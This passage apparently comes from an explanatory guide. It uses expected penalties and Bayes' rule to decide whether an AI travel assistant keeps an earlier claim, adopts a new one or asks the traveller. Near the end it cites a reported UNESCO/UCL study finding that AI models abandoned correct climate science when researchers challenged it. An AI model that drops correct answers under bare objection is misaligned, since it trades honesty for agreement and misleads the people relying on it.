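A sensible default is to keep an earlier claim and reconsider it only if something relevant has happened since. To apply this rule, a checker has to read the turns between that claim and the new one, which a pairwise comparison ignores.

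### Keep, adopt or ask

Once a checker has found a real conflict, the assistant can keep the old claim and change the draft, adopt the new claim and say so, or ask the traveller. The contradiction score doesn't help with this choice, because a score of 0.96 between "closed on Mondays" and "open on Mondays" would be the same whichever claim was false.

The choice depends on how likely the old claim is to be correct and how serious each mistake would be. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for sending the traveller to a closed museum, 4 for skipping an open one, and 1 for asking a question. If $p$ is the probability that the old claim is correct and the museum is closed on Mondays, the expected penalty is $4(1-p)$ for keeping the old claim and $10p$ for adopting the new one.

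| Situation | $p$ | Keep | Adopt | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the draft puts the museum on Monday for no stated reason | 0.90 | **0.4** | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| the traveller objects without giving a reason | 0.60 | 1.6 | 6.0 | **1.0** |
| the museum's website lists new Monday hours | 0.05 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The lowest cost in the last row is 0.5, for adopting the new claim. All the numbers are invented, but the drop from 0.90 to 0.60 shows why a bare objection still deserves some attention. If 90% of the assistant's claims are correct, and travellers object to 5% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, then a claim that draws an objection has a 60% chance of being correct:

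$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.30} = 0.6$$

People often object because they know something, even if they don't say what. An objection is therefore a reason to check the leaflet again or ask where the traveller saw other hours, but not to announce that the museum is open. If the same traveller repeats the objection without adding anything, the probability that the museum is open should hardly change. In the climate experiment, the objections carried no information because the researchers disputed answers they knew to be correct.

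Each choice requires different information. To keep the old claim, the assistant needs to know where it came from and whether anything has since made it out of date. To adopt the new claim, the assistant needs a reason to believe it and a list of the plans that relied on the old one. If the change is to a promise, the assistant also needs to know whether the person asking is entitled to release it from that promise. Asking the traveller is useful only if they are likely to know the answer. The traveller knows whether nuts are fine, but the assistant would do better to check opening hours on the museum's website.

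Judging new evidence is error-prone. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* reports that the UCL researchers also gave models new information and asked whether it supported or contradicted established findings. Even the strongest models averaged only 75% accuracy. An assistant that adopted every claim with apparent evidence behind it would therefore make many mistakes, and there is more reason to ask the user first when a mistake could do serious harm. If the traveller's cousin has a nut allergy, for example, a short question is a minor inconvenience compared with the harm a slice of walnut cake could do.
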